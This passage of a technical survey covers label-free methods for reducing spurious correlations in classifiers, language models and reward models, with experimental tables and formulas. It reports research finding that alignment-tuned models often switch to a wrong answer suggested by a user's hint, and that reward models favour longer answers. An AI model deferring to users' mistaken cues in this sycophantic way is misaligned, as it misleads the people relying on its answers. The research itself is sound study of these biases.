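Suppose an inference dataset has three equally common labels. The word "nobody" appears in 1% of the hypotheses, and 90% of those are contradictions, with the rest split evenly between the other two labels. The magnitude for "nobody" is 0.93. The word "outside" appears in 20% of the hypotheses, and 40% of those are entailments, again with the rest split evenly. The magnitude for "outside" is 0.01. Only "nobody" exceeds a threshold of 0.1, so the prevalence is 1%, and every hypothesis without "nobody" is bias-neutral.

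Earlier papers often measured a bias by the share of a feature's examples that belong to one class. This share is misleading when the classes are uneven. If 95% of all comments are harmless, then 95% of the comments containing some unrelated word will be harmless too, so the share is high even though the divergence is zero.

The two main examples of real data are COCO, a large collection of photographs from the internet, and COMPAS, which contains a commercial algorithm's estimates of how likely convicted people are to reoffend. The correlation is between men and skateboards in COCO, and between race and estimated risk in COMPAS. At a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence is 0.08 in COCO and 0.15 in COMPAS, compared with 1 in the usual benchmarks.

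Part of this difference is arithmetic. Suppose a task has two equally common classes, and a feature that appears in 5% of the examples raises the probability of one class from 50% to 95%. The other examples must balance this out, but there are 19 times as many of them, so the absence of the feature lowers the probability of that class by only 2.4 points and is almost useless for prediction.

Uneven class sizes have a similar effect. Suppose 5% of a set of photographs show waterbirds, 5% have water in the background, and 90% of the photographs with water show waterbirds. Water then has a magnitude of 1.99 and land has a magnitude of 0.07, so at a threshold of 0.1 only water counts as biased and the prevalence is 5%. Kuang and colleagues prove that, with two classes and a spurious attribute with two values, both values can be strongly biased only if each is about as common as its class and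 the classes are roughly balanced.

Some ordinary data meet these conditions. Kuang's team notes that heavy make-up and gender are related in CelebA much as the features are in constructed benchmarks. The figures for COCO and COMPAS also cover one attribute each. A dataset with many rare spurious features could have a much larger share of examples with at least one.

### How neutral examples lose their weight

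Low prevalence changes what the auxiliary model learns. If nearly every digit has its usual colour, the model can reach a low loss from colour alone. But if only red is informative, and only a tenth of the images are red, the model has to learn the shapes of the digits to reduce its loss on the rest, so it learns the task from these neutral images and ends up with a low loss on them.

LfF gives an example little weight when the auxiliary model's loss is low, so it now discounts most of the neutral images. In the hypothetical case below, the main model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 on every image:

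| Kind of image | Images | Auxiliary model's probability for the right answer | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 98 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 3% |
| Neutral, typical | 855 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 30% |
| Neutral, difficult | 45 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 63% |
| Conflicting | 2 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 3% |

The 45 difficult digits count for twice as much as the 855 typical ones, though neither group is related to the bias. The main model learns mostly from untidy handwriting, and the two images that conflict with the bias have little effect on it. JTT has the same weakness, because neutral examples that the first model classifies correctly stay out of the error set.

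Kuang and colleagues tracked LfF's weights on a version of Colored MNIST with one informative colour and found that it gave the neutral images little weight. They argue that this wastes the most useful data, since neutral examples show the intended feature without interference from the spurious one.

### Hiding the intended feature from the auxiliary model

Their repair, Debias in Destruction (DiD), damages the auxiliary model's training examples so that the intended feature is hard to learn. If $M_b$ is the auxiliary model, $\ell_b$ its usual loss and $T$ the transformation that does the damage, the new loss is

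$$\ell_b\big(M_b(T(x)),\, y\big)$$

For most image datasets, $T$ cuts each picture into square patches and shuffles them. This breaks up the shape of a digit but keeps the background colour. For text, $T$ shuffles the words within each sentence, which removes much of the meaning but keeps individual words such as "nobody". The procedure for training the main model stays the same.

When the data has no bias, the auxiliary model can learn almost nothing from shuffled digits. If it gives each of the ten digits equal probability, its loss is 2.3 on every image. With the main model's probabilities from the table, every image would get a weight of 0.82, so training would be close to ordinary training.

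The experiments used four versions of Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. In the usual benchmark version, each of the ten colours or types of damage matches its class in 98% of cases. In the rare version, only one of them does. In the weak version, all ten match their class in 50% of cases, and in the last version there is no bias. The table gives average accuracy on balanced test sets:

| Training data | Colored MNIST: ordinary | LfF | LfF with DiD | Corrupted CIFAR-10: ordinary | LfF | LfF with DiD |
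|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual benchmark | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 41.5% |
| Rare bias | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% | 65.1% | 54.1% | 63.1% |
| Weak bias | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% | 64.3% | 55.4% | 62.8% |
| No bias | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% | 67.9% | 52.0% | 57.3% |

LfF beats ordinary training only on the usual benchmark, and elsewhere it loses accuracy without becoming more robust. When few Colored MNIST images carried the bias, LfF's accuracy on images that conflicted with the bias was 58.0%, compared with 85.2% for ordinary training. Lee and colleagues' filter, which removes suspected conflicting images before training the auxiliary model, reduced the loss in accuracy but didn't eliminate it. On unbiased Colored MNIST, LfF with this filter scored 84.1%.

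DiD recovers most of the accuracy that LfF loses, but on the rare and weak biases it mostly just matches ordinary training. Its clearest improvement is on images that conflict with the rare colour bias, where accuracy rose from 85.2% with ordinary training to 90.5% with DiD. There was no comparable improvement on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Kuang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains there to the objects' texture and colour, which survive the shuffling and let the auxiliary model keep learning the task.

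The averages also hide an overcorrection. DisEnt, another label-free method, creates new training examples by swapping features between images. Combined with Lee's filter and DiD, it scored 85.7% on the rare version of Colored MNIST, but only 32.0% on images where the informative colour appears with its usual digit, compared with 99.3% for ordinary training. The main model seems to have learned that the colour rules out that digit. These images barely affect the average because they make up only about 1% of the balanced test set.

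The weak version is a poor test of low prevalence. By the formula above, each of its colours has a magnitude of about 0.37, so at the threshold used for COCO and COMPAS its prevalence would be 1. Kuang's team also counts no neutral examples in it. LfF probably fails on it for a related reason: predicting from colour is wrong half of the time, so the auxiliary model has to learn the digits.

### Results on ordinary datasets

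Kuang and colleagues also applied DiD to JTT on three datasets whose biases nobody planted. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | JTT with DiD | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 76.4% | 73.0% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| CivilComments | 50.9% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.2% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 73.1% | 81.6% | 91.5% |

On MNLI, JTT did worse than ordinary training, and adding DiD didn't quite make up the loss. On the other two datasets, JTT did much better than ordinary training even without DiD, so label-free methods don't always fail outside constructed benchmarks.

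The MNLI result also reverses Liu and colleagues' earlier one. JTT scored almost the same in both experiments, but ordinary training scored 8.5 points higher here, which is why JTT falls behind it. Kuang and colleagues used the default settings from the original papers for the methods they compared, and worst-group accuracy depends heavily on such settings.

JTT's settings may also explain part of DiD's gain on Waterbirds. DiD raised JTT's worst-group accuracy from 65.3% to 82.7%, close to group DRO's 83.5%. But Liu and colleagues had already reached 86.7% with JTT alone, after tuning it with group labels.

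### What the repair assumes

DiD needs no description of the bias, but someone has to know the intended feature and how to destroy it. Kuang and colleagues consider this reasonable because people usually know what they want a model to learn. For CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour, they converted the portraits to greyscale instead of shuffling them.

Choosing to shuffle patches supplies the kind of outside information that Lin and colleagues proved necessary. In their MCOLOR dataset, colour is the intended feature and shape the spurious one. Shuffling patches would destroy the shape but preserve the colour, so the auxiliary model would learn to use colour and the main model would learn to avoid it. Whether shuffling helps or harms therefore depends on which feature someone wants the model to use.

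The bias must also remain in the input after it is damaged. Shuffling the words preserves a link between negation and contradiction, because all the words are still there. But a model that answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeats a continuous stretch of the premise relies on word order, which shuffling removes. In BFFHQ, age and gender are visible in the same facial features, so it would be hard to scramble one and keep the other.

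Conversely, shuffling may preserve some of the task along with the bias. An insult is often recognisable from a single word, so an auxiliary model trained on shuffled comments can still learn a good deal about toxicity. It would then have a low loss on some neutral comments because it had learned the task rather than the bias, which is the problem DiD was meant to solve.

The amount of damage also matters. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with the rare bias, patches of 8 by 8 pixels raised LfF's average accuracy from 54.1% to 63.1%. Accuracy was 55.4% with 4-pixel patches and 53.7% with 16-pixel patches. Masking the centre of each image with a 32-pixel square gave 55.8%. The images are 32 pixels wide, so if the square is measured at that scale, it covers the whole image. An auxiliary model that receives no image information would then do about as well as most of the shuffling methods, which suggests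 that gains of a point or two aren't evidence that the auxiliary model has captured the bias. Finding the one patch size that works well also requires suitable validation data, and a balanced validation set would again require knowing the bias.

DiD can also help discover biases. Kuang's team added it to B2T, a method that looks for keywords describing the images a biased model gets wrong. On an already known bias in CelebA, this raised the keyword scores slightly. The score for "actor" as a bias keyword for blond hair rose from 0.125 to 0.188, and the score for "actress" among people who aren't blond rose from 2.188 to 2.297.

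### Other tests with mild or absent bias

Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, independently found that label-free methods do harm when the bias is mild. They varied the share of conflicting images in Corrupted CIFAR-10. With ten classes, a share of 90% means no bias, because a random type of damage matches the class a tenth of the time. The table gives accuracy on an unbiased test set, including DisEnt (which they call DFA) and SelecMix, Hwang and colleagues' method of blending images:

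| Conflicting share | Ordinary training | LfF | DisEnt | SelecMix | Ordinary training, then self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.2% | 46.2% | 45.0% | 54.9% | 49.3% |
| 20% | 59.5% | 59.8% | 60.3% | 62.1% | 62.8% |
| 30% | 65.6% | 60.6% | 64.2% | 62.2% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 71.3% | 60.4% | 66.0% | 62.5% | 70.6% |
| 90% (no bias) | 76.0% | 63.4% | 66.6% | 65.8% | 73.6% |

LfF's advantage nearly disappears at 20%, and by 30% ordinary training outperforms all three earlier methods. On unbiased data LfF loses 12.6 points, compared with 15.9 in Kuang's experiment. But every image in this dataset has some type of damage, so the experiment varies the strength of the bias without adding neutral examples. The results therefore support the finding about unbiased data more directly than the explanation for rare biases.

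The last column shows Jung and colleagues' own method, which makes a smaller change to a finished model. It starts from self-influence, an estimate of how much the loss on a training example $z$ would rise if that example were left out of training:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{self}}(z) = \nabla_\theta \ell(z,\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z,\theta)$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. An example has high self-influence when the rest of the data doesn't help the model predict it. Researchers use self-influence to find mislabeled examples, but it worked poorly for finding examples that conflict with the bias. In most tests, fewer than 25% of the examples selected this way were conflicting, probably because a waterbird on land still shares many features with other waterbirds.

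The measure became more precise when Jung's team computed it on a model trained for only five passes with LfF's GCE loss, before the model had learned much of the task. They do this with three models and keep the examples that score among the 100 highest in their class on all three. They then fine-tune the finished model on these examples and random batches from the rest of the data. Because the model has already learned from all the examples, a poor selection does less damage. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 68.7% to 87.6%, while accuracy on unbiased Corrupted CIFAR-10 fell by 2.5 points. Unlike DiD, the method doesn't require anyone to specify the intended feature, but it still assumes that a model learns the bias first.

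The two papers report opposite results for LfF on NICO, a collection of animal photographs in which some contexts, such as dogs on grass, are more common than others. Kuang and colleagues measured 51.7% for LfF and 42.6% for ordinary training, while Jung and colleagues measured 34.6% for LfF and 39.6% for ordinary training. Both trained on an uneven mix of contexts, so a single result on such data is weak evidence of whether LfF will help.

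*Diffusing DeBias*, which trains its auxiliary model on generated images, is a partial counterexample. Ciranni and colleagues found that it lost no accuracy on unbiased data, but that test doesn't show whether the method can find a rare bias. If most of a class were neutral, the generator would mostly produce neutral images, and the auxiliary model could learn the task from them.

More recent work, including the BiasedMNIST tests by De Moura Matos and colleagues, still uses very strong biases. In 2026, Seo and colleagues tested methods on training sets in which every image is bias-aligned and found that existing methods often did worse than guessing on bias-conflicting images.

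In *BAdd*, Sarridis (2025) criticises the benchmarks for a different reason. Existing methods do well when researchers inject a single bias into a dataset, but struggle with the combinations of biases that occur naturally in image collections. BAdd addresses this by giving the model features that encode the spurious attributes during training, so someone must identify those attributes first.

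## Why free-text generation is harder to debias than classification

The methods described so far train classifiers, which choose from a short list of answers, whereas a language model writes its answer one token at a time. It first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text (pretraining), then trains further on pairs of instructions and answers (instruction tuning). *Causal-Guided Active Learning for Debiasing Large Language Models* (Du, Sun et al., 2024) claims that methods based on a biased auxiliary model are hard to adapt to generative language models. Trying JTT on a small instruction dataset shows the first problems.

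Suppose the dataset has 1,000 examples. Of these, 300 ask whether a review is positive or negative, 300 are natural language inference questions, and 400 are open requests such as "Write a short story about a nurse's day". Say JTT's auxiliary model gets 15 of the sentiment questions and 100 of the inference questions wrong. It will almost never reproduce the dataset's own story word for word, so every open request also counts as an error. If the main model then counts each error six times, as JTT did on its text datasets, the mix of tasks changes:

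| Part of the dataset | Examples | Errors | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment questions | 300 | 15 | 30% | 10% |
| Inference questions | 300 | 100 | 30% | 22% |
| Open requests | 400 | 400 | 40% | 67% |

Open requests now make up two thirds of the training data, whether or not they have anything to do with a bias.

### What the loss on a long answer measures

"Misclassified" has no clear meaning for a story, because a request for one has many good answers. LfF doesn't need a line between right and wrong, since it compares the losses of two models. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, the loss is

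$$\ell(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This sum mixes the content of the answer with its wording and length. Suppose the auxiliary model associates nurses with women. Where the story first needs a pronoun, it gives "she" a probability of 0.9 and "he" 0.1, while the main model gives each 0.5. The other 39 tokens of the story cost both models 1.5 each on average. For comparison, take a question with two possible one-word answers, to which the models assign the same probabilities as to the pronouns:

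| Answer | Kind of example | Auxiliary model's loss | Main model's loss | LfF's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | bias-aligned | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| One word | bias-conflicting | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 40-token story | bias-aligned | 58.6 | 59.2 | 0.50 |
| 40-token story | bias-conflicting | 60.8 | 59.2 | 0.51 |

The conflicting example gets almost six times the weight of the aligned one when the answers are single words, but nearly the same weight when they are stories. The choice of pronoun changes the auxiliary model's loss by 2.2, while replacing a word of probability 0.3 with one of probability 0.01 raises it by 3.4.

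Length has an even larger effect. A 200-token story with the same loss per token has a total loss of 300, so a method that selects examples by total loss would mostly select long answers. Averaging the loss over tokens removes this preference but doesn't help LfF, whose weight stays the same when both models' losses shrink by the same factor. Comparing the models token by token would make the pronoun's effect detectable again, but it would also give extra weight to any other word on which the auxiliary model has a higher loss than the main model, such as an unusual name.

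Neither pronoun is wrong in any single story, and the bias only appears across many stories. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern in 25 language models, each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time. The answers formed two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Both metaphors are reasonable answers, so the loss on a single example can't show that models overuse them.

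Another option is to have a model grade the answers and treat low grades as errors. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people compare each pair of answers to open requests, and these people often disagreed about which answer was better. Language models acting as judges, and reward models, which score answers to represent human preferences, matched human ratings less closely on the answers people disagreed about. A low grade may therefore reflect a difference in taste rather than an error.

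### Keeping only the questions with fixed answers

This difficulty doesn't arise for questions with fixed answers. If a model must choose between "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", its answer is right or wrong and its loss depends on a single choice. One could therefore look for biases only in these questions, as Du and colleagues do when they test their method, CAL, on datasets with a clear set of possible answers.

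Covering only closed-ended tasks may leave out most of what people use language models for. Jiang and colleagues sorted requests that users had sent to GPT-4 and found that about 75% were open-ended (26,070, against 8,817 closed-ended). The sample included only short English requests, and it shows what users ask for rather than what training data contains.

The share of training examples with fixed answers depends on how people built the dataset. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) describes two common datasets. Flan combines more than 1,000 language-processing tasks in which each example is a single instruction and answer, while Tulu-2 consists of conversations between users and assistants. Searching for biases only in examples with fixed answers would probably leave out much more of Tulu-2 than of Flan.

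Training data can include free text even when a question has a fixed answer. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) train models on both the final answers to logic questions and the reasoning that leads to them. The answer is easy to check, but a loss over the whole text depends mostly on the wording of the reasoning.

### Features that are spurious in only some tasks

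Removing the open requests from the example dataset leaves two tasks with fixed answers, inference and sentiment. Each starts with half of the examples, but JTT's weighting changes the split to 68% inference and 32% sentiment. The auxiliary model makes fewer errors on sentiment partly because single words are good evidence for that task. "Terrible" is real evidence of whether a reviewer liked a film, while "nobody" is a spurious cue in an inference question, but the weighting treats both the same way.

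*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where the unwanted feature is knowledge about the world. The argument is that all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. A model makes a mistake if it uses its knowledge about diamonds to judge the argument valid, but it needs the same knowledge to answer a factual question about them.

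A user's comments about the answer can also help or mislead a model. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds sentences such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer" to multiple-choice questions where C is wrong. A model should ignore this hint, but in most conversations it should pay attention to what the user believes and wants.

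According to Du and colleagues, a biased feature's correlation with the answer changes from one dataset to another, while the relationship between a text's meaning and what follows it doesn't. This distinction is harder to apply to individual features in a mixture of tasks. For example, "terrible" predicts the answer in sentiment questions but not in inference questions, and that difference doesn't make it spurious in either.

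Training a separate auxiliary model for each task would avoid some of these mistakes, but it requires task labels and enough data per task. Itzhak and colleagues reduced Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 for their experiments, which leaves fewer than 350 per task on average. Utama and colleagues used 500 to 2,000 for an auxiliary model. The full Flan has enough data, but conversations don't divide neatly into tasks. The DiD repair has a similar problem, because someone would have to decide for each task which feature a model should use and how to destroy it.

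### Biases from pretraining

An auxiliary model is supposed to learn its bias from the data the main model will train on. But if a language model already associates nurses with women after pretraining, an auxiliary copy of it starts with the same association, and its errors reflect both pretraining and the instruction data. A smaller auxiliary model with different pretraining could have biases that the main model doesn't. The instruction data may also contain too few stories about male nurses for upweighting them to change much.

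How much this matters depends on where the biases come from, and the evidence is mixed. In 2023, Itzhak and colleagues tested language models before and after tuning for biases known from human psychology. They measured how much an irrelevant change to a question shifts a model's choices. If a model picks a given option in 90% of the altered questions and 70% of the originals, its bias score is 0.20. For the certainty effect, a preference for a sure payment over a gamble with a higher expected value, the score rose from 0.00 in the original GPT-3 to 0.67 in a version tuned on instructions and human feedback, and from 0.03 to 0.29 in Mistral. This suggested that tuning introduces or strengthens such biases, but it couldn't show whether pretraining had already made the models prone to them.

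In 2025, Itzhak and colleagues tested this by tuning OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two instruction datasets, Flan and Tulu-2, three times each. They then scored every resulting model on 32 biases. Models that shared a pretrained model had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well a grouping fits, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Even the highest score is low, so models with the same pretraining still differed considerably. But the same tendency appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

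Two studies from 2026 point in different directions. Gupta and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of five models on multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a user's suggestion, a distracting fact or a fake earlier answer. They counted how often a model that was right without the cue switched to the wrong answer the cue suggested:

| Model | Switches, base version | Switches, tuned version (approximate) |
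|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | 3,680 |

Four of the five base models hardly ever followed the cues. A model that always answered "A" would never switch either, so the counts alone don't show that these models were good at resisting the cues. But Gupta and colleagues also found only weak traces of the cues in these models' internal activations. They attribute the tendency to follow cues largely to alignment tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The exception, Qwen, may have picked up the tendency because its developers used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, though the experiment couldn't test this.

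Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found differences between models that tuning did not easily remove. They trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data, then used them to score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher, such as "freedom" and "success", while the Gemma version ranked words about relationships higher, such as "love". The pretrained models' word probabilities differed in the same way.

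The gap narrowed early in training, then stabilised about a third of the way through. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 or more preference pairs to reduce it substantially, and that many didn't close the gap between reward models built from Qwen and either of the others. A gap also remained in Llama and Gemma reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities.

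These findings are compatible, because pretraining could leave a tendency that appears in a model's answers only after tuning. The studies also measure different things. Gupta's team compares how strongly models follow cues before and after tuning, while the swapping experiment compares tuned models with each other. An auxiliary model has the best chance of finding biases that the instruction data creates, but even Gupta's results don't show that instruction data is the cause, because developers usually also train assistants on human preferences. CAL instead looks for bias using a language model's own errors, and GRASP examines the weights of an ordinary fine-tune.

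Gui and Ji try to remove biases from both stages at once. A language model replaces the events in a logic question, such as "husbands set the alarm", with placeholders, which then become random letters. A model trained on the result can't use what it already associates with husbands or alarms, and it can't learn new associations because the letters keep changing. With 100 training examples, models of about 3 billion parameters outperformed larger ones on two reasoning benchmarks. The method depends on knowing that only the logical structure determines the answer, which isn't true of a request for a story, where the events are part of what the user wants.

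### Whether a generative model learns the bias first

Most label-free methods assume that a model learns the bias before the task. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tests whether a model relies less on spurious features when it has to generate the whole input.

An ordinary classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given an input. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the input given the label, and uses Bayes' rule to choose a class:

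$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \; p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

For text, Li and colleagues put a class token at the start of each comment and train a small language model to predict the rest. To classify a new comment, they try each class token and choose the one that makes the comment most probable. For images, they use a diffusion model. To generate a photograph of a bird, the model must learn what the bird looks like, not just the background.

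They trained all models from scratch and chose the settings without group labels:

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, generative | Average, ordinary training | Average, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 79.4% | 88.8% | 96.8% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 69.4% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 61.4% | 90.6% | 79.8% |

The generative classifier also did better on medical and satellite images from new hospitals or later years. On CelebA, though, an ordinary classifier trained on class-balanced data had almost the same worst-group accuracy, 68.9%. On CivilComments, the improvement came with a drop of almost 11 points in average accuracy.

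Li and colleagues also measured how strongly individual CivilComments examples influenced training. In the ordinary classifier, the influence of examples that fit the bias soon faded, while the influence of the minority group, toxic comments about Black people, started high and declined later. In the generative classifier, the two groups had similar influence throughout. An auxiliary model trained as a generative classifier would probably detect bias-conflicting examples poorly, because they influence its training about as much as the others do.

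This doesn't settle what happens in instruction tuning, which trains a model to predict the answer from the prompt. The prompt plays the part of $x$ and the answer that of $y$, so the objective is $p(y \mid x)$ even though the model generates text. Another experiment on CivilComments shows why this difference is important. The architecture and size of the model stayed the same, and only what it had to predict changed:

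| What the model predicts | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The label from the comment | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The comment, then its label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The comment from its label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The middle row is closest to a language model that has learned to predict text and then answers a question about it. Learning to generate the comment did not protect the model when it still predicted the label from the comment. These models were small and not pretrained, so a large language model might behave differently.

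The effect of long answers on shortcut learning is also unknown. Writing a good summary requires using much of the prompt, which may make a single shortcut less useful than it is for a one-word label. But a model can also lower its loss by improving its wording without using the prompt any better. The experiments with generative classifiers covered only classification, so they don't show what a model learns first when it is trained on free-text answers. Li and colleagues suggest applying $p(x \mid y)$ to language-model tasks in future work, but an open request has no short list of answers to try.

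The generative objective also has weaknesses. In a simulation, Li and colleagues compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier. When the intended feature predicted the label very consistently, the generative method barely used the spurious feature after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. But when the intended feature was noisier, the generative method did worse on both ordinary and shifted data.

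### Damage to other abilities

A classifier performs one task, but a language model performs many, and its fine-tuning data may not cover them all. Du and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a model to remove a bias makes it worse at other tasks. They cite ExT5 and MFTCoder, but both papers are about training on many tasks at once, so they are not direct evidence about debiasing.

There is better evidence that fine-tuning in general causes such damage. In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an image network on other sets of photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet, the collection it had first learned from, fell from 69.8% to 19.6%. To reduce this forgetting, they weight each example according to the pretrained model's loss $\ell_i$:

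$$w_i = \exp(-\ell_i/\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the median loss, so an example with three times that loss gets about a seventh of the weight of an example at the median. With these weights, the network kept 65.2% accuracy on ImageNet, while its accuracy on the new datasets was 83.9% instead of 89.1%. When the language model Gemma 2 2B was fine-tuned on mathematics, the weights preserved 5.4% more accuracy on general tests and reduced accuracy on mathematics problems by 0.8%.

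LfF and JTT give hard examples more weight, whereas Sanyal and colleagues give them less. They compare their formula with a form of distributionally robust optimisation that reverses the sign in the exponent, so an example with three times the median loss counts about seven times as much as one at the median. They argue that this weighting would encourage forgetting because it pulls the model further from its pretrained state. The argument applies less directly to label-free methods, which select examples that are hard for the auxiliary model but not necessarily for the pretrained one.

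Attempts to remove a named social bias can also have side effects. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) measured them with a score that combines language ability with the absence of stereotypes. Interventions against profession bias lowered this score by 3.16 points on average for questions about professions. Interventions against racial bias lowered it by 1.70 points for questions about race and 3.20 for questions about professions. Reweighting with an auxiliary model could plausibly damage a language model too, but this evidence is indirect and doesn't show how large the damage would be.

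### Tuning and evaluation

When Li and colleagues tuned LfF and JTT without group labels, neither helped much on the usual image datasets. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 28.9% with LfF and 32.9% with JTT, close to the 32.2% from ordinary training. On CelebA, both did worse, with 34.0% and 42.1% compared with 50.5% from ordinary training.

Group labels for an instruction dataset would have to cover different spurious features for each kind of task. For open requests, people would first have to agree on what counts as a good answer. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 judgments from people about which answers they preferred, 25 per example, but these judgments don't identify the spurious features the answers relied on.

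Du and colleagues evaluated CAL with tests for known biases, including HANS and two tests for social stereotypes, BBQ and UNQOVER. Such tests tend to use short answers because they are easy to score. Gupta and colleagues asked for a single letter without any reasoning, and left out two of the biases in their source benchmark because they didn't fit this format. One of the two was a model's tendency to change its answer over several turns of conversation when the user asks if it is sure.

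Christian and colleagues mainly used one-word answers, which let them check every possible token instead of a sample of answers. They cite earlier experiments in which longer responses, including some of nine tokens, showed similar patterns. This is some evidence that short answers can reveal a bias that also affects longer ones, but stories and essays are much longer than nine tokens.

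## Subtracting a biased model in reward models and in decoding

A request for a story has no single right answer, but people can say which of two stories they prefer. Reward models learn from such comparisons, each of which is a two-class classification problem. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) therefore applied the product of experts to reward models. Contrastive decoding makes a similar correction later, while a language model is generating text.

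### Reward models and the length of answers

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a number, $r(x,y)$. Developers train it on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. They then train a language model to write answers that earn high rewards, a process known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The difference between two rewards gives the probability that people prefer the first answer:

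$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

A difference of 1.5, for example, means a probability of 0.82. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss on people's choices. As with fixed-answer questions, a prediction is either right or wrong, however long the two answers are.

Length is a common spurious feature. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found strong correlations between reward and length on three preference datasets. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs in rm-static, a collection of dialogues. Those 58% are bias-aligned, and the pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer are bias-conflicting.

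This correlation is much weaker than the 95% in Waterbirds, but RLHF can magnify it. A language model trained to maximise the reward will write longer answers if length raises the reward even slightly.

### A second expert for the bias

Shen and colleagues train two reward models together. The main expert has 7 billion parameters and starts from an instruction-tuned model. The biased expert has 560 million parameters, and is kept small for the same reason that the text classifiers described earlier were kept weak. It is also trained with a higher learning rate, because earlier work suggested that small models with high learning rates learn simpler patterns. The paper describes this rate as typically three times the main expert's, but the values it lists differ by a factor of only 1.6.

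Shen and colleagues also damage the biased expert's input by adding random noise to the vectors that represent its tokens. Like word shuffling, this obscures the meaning of an answer but preserves its length.

The paper's formula takes logarithms of the rewards themselves, although rewards can be negative. The usual product of experts combines probabilities instead, which for two answers amounts to adding the experts' reward differences:

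$$\hat P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d_{\text{main}} + d_{\text{biased}})$$

Here $d$ is an expert's reward for $y_1$ minus its reward for $y_2$. Suppose the biased expert favours the longer answer by 1.5 and the main expert has no preference yet. If people preferred the longer answer, the two experts together give it a probability of 0.82, and the gradient with respect to the main expert's $d$ has size 0.18, compared with 0.50 in ordinary training. If people preferred the shorter answer, the gradient has size 0.82. The main expert therefore learns most from pairs in which length is misleading.

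This sum doesn't determine which expert learns what, because moving a preference for length from one expert to the other leaves the combined prediction and the loss unchanged. Clark and colleagues' joint method had a separate loss term that rewarded the small model for learning simple patterns. Shen's loss has no such term, so what each expert learns depends entirely on the biased expert's size, learning rate and noise.

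### Shorter answers, and whether they are better

After training, Shen and colleagues discard the biased expert and use the main expert for RLHF. The effect was largest for a language model tuned on the Alpaca instruction data. The table shows the average length of its answers on two datasets, HH and rm-static, and their scores from a separate reward model built on GPT-J. The lengths must be in characters, since the answers were limited to 512 tokens.

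| Source of the reward | Length, HH | Length, rm-static | Separate score, HH | Separate score, rm-static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RLHF) | 513 | 532 | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| Ordinary reward model | 689 | 721 | 0.241 | 0.291 |
| Main expert | 586 | 617 | 0.221 | 0.289 |
| Biased expert alone | 684 | 713 | 0.148 | 0.152 |

Training on the main expert's reward prevented more than half of the growth in length. Training on the biased expert's reward made answers almost as long as ordinary RLHF did, but their separate scores fell below the starting point, which is consistent with the biased expert rewarding length without quality.

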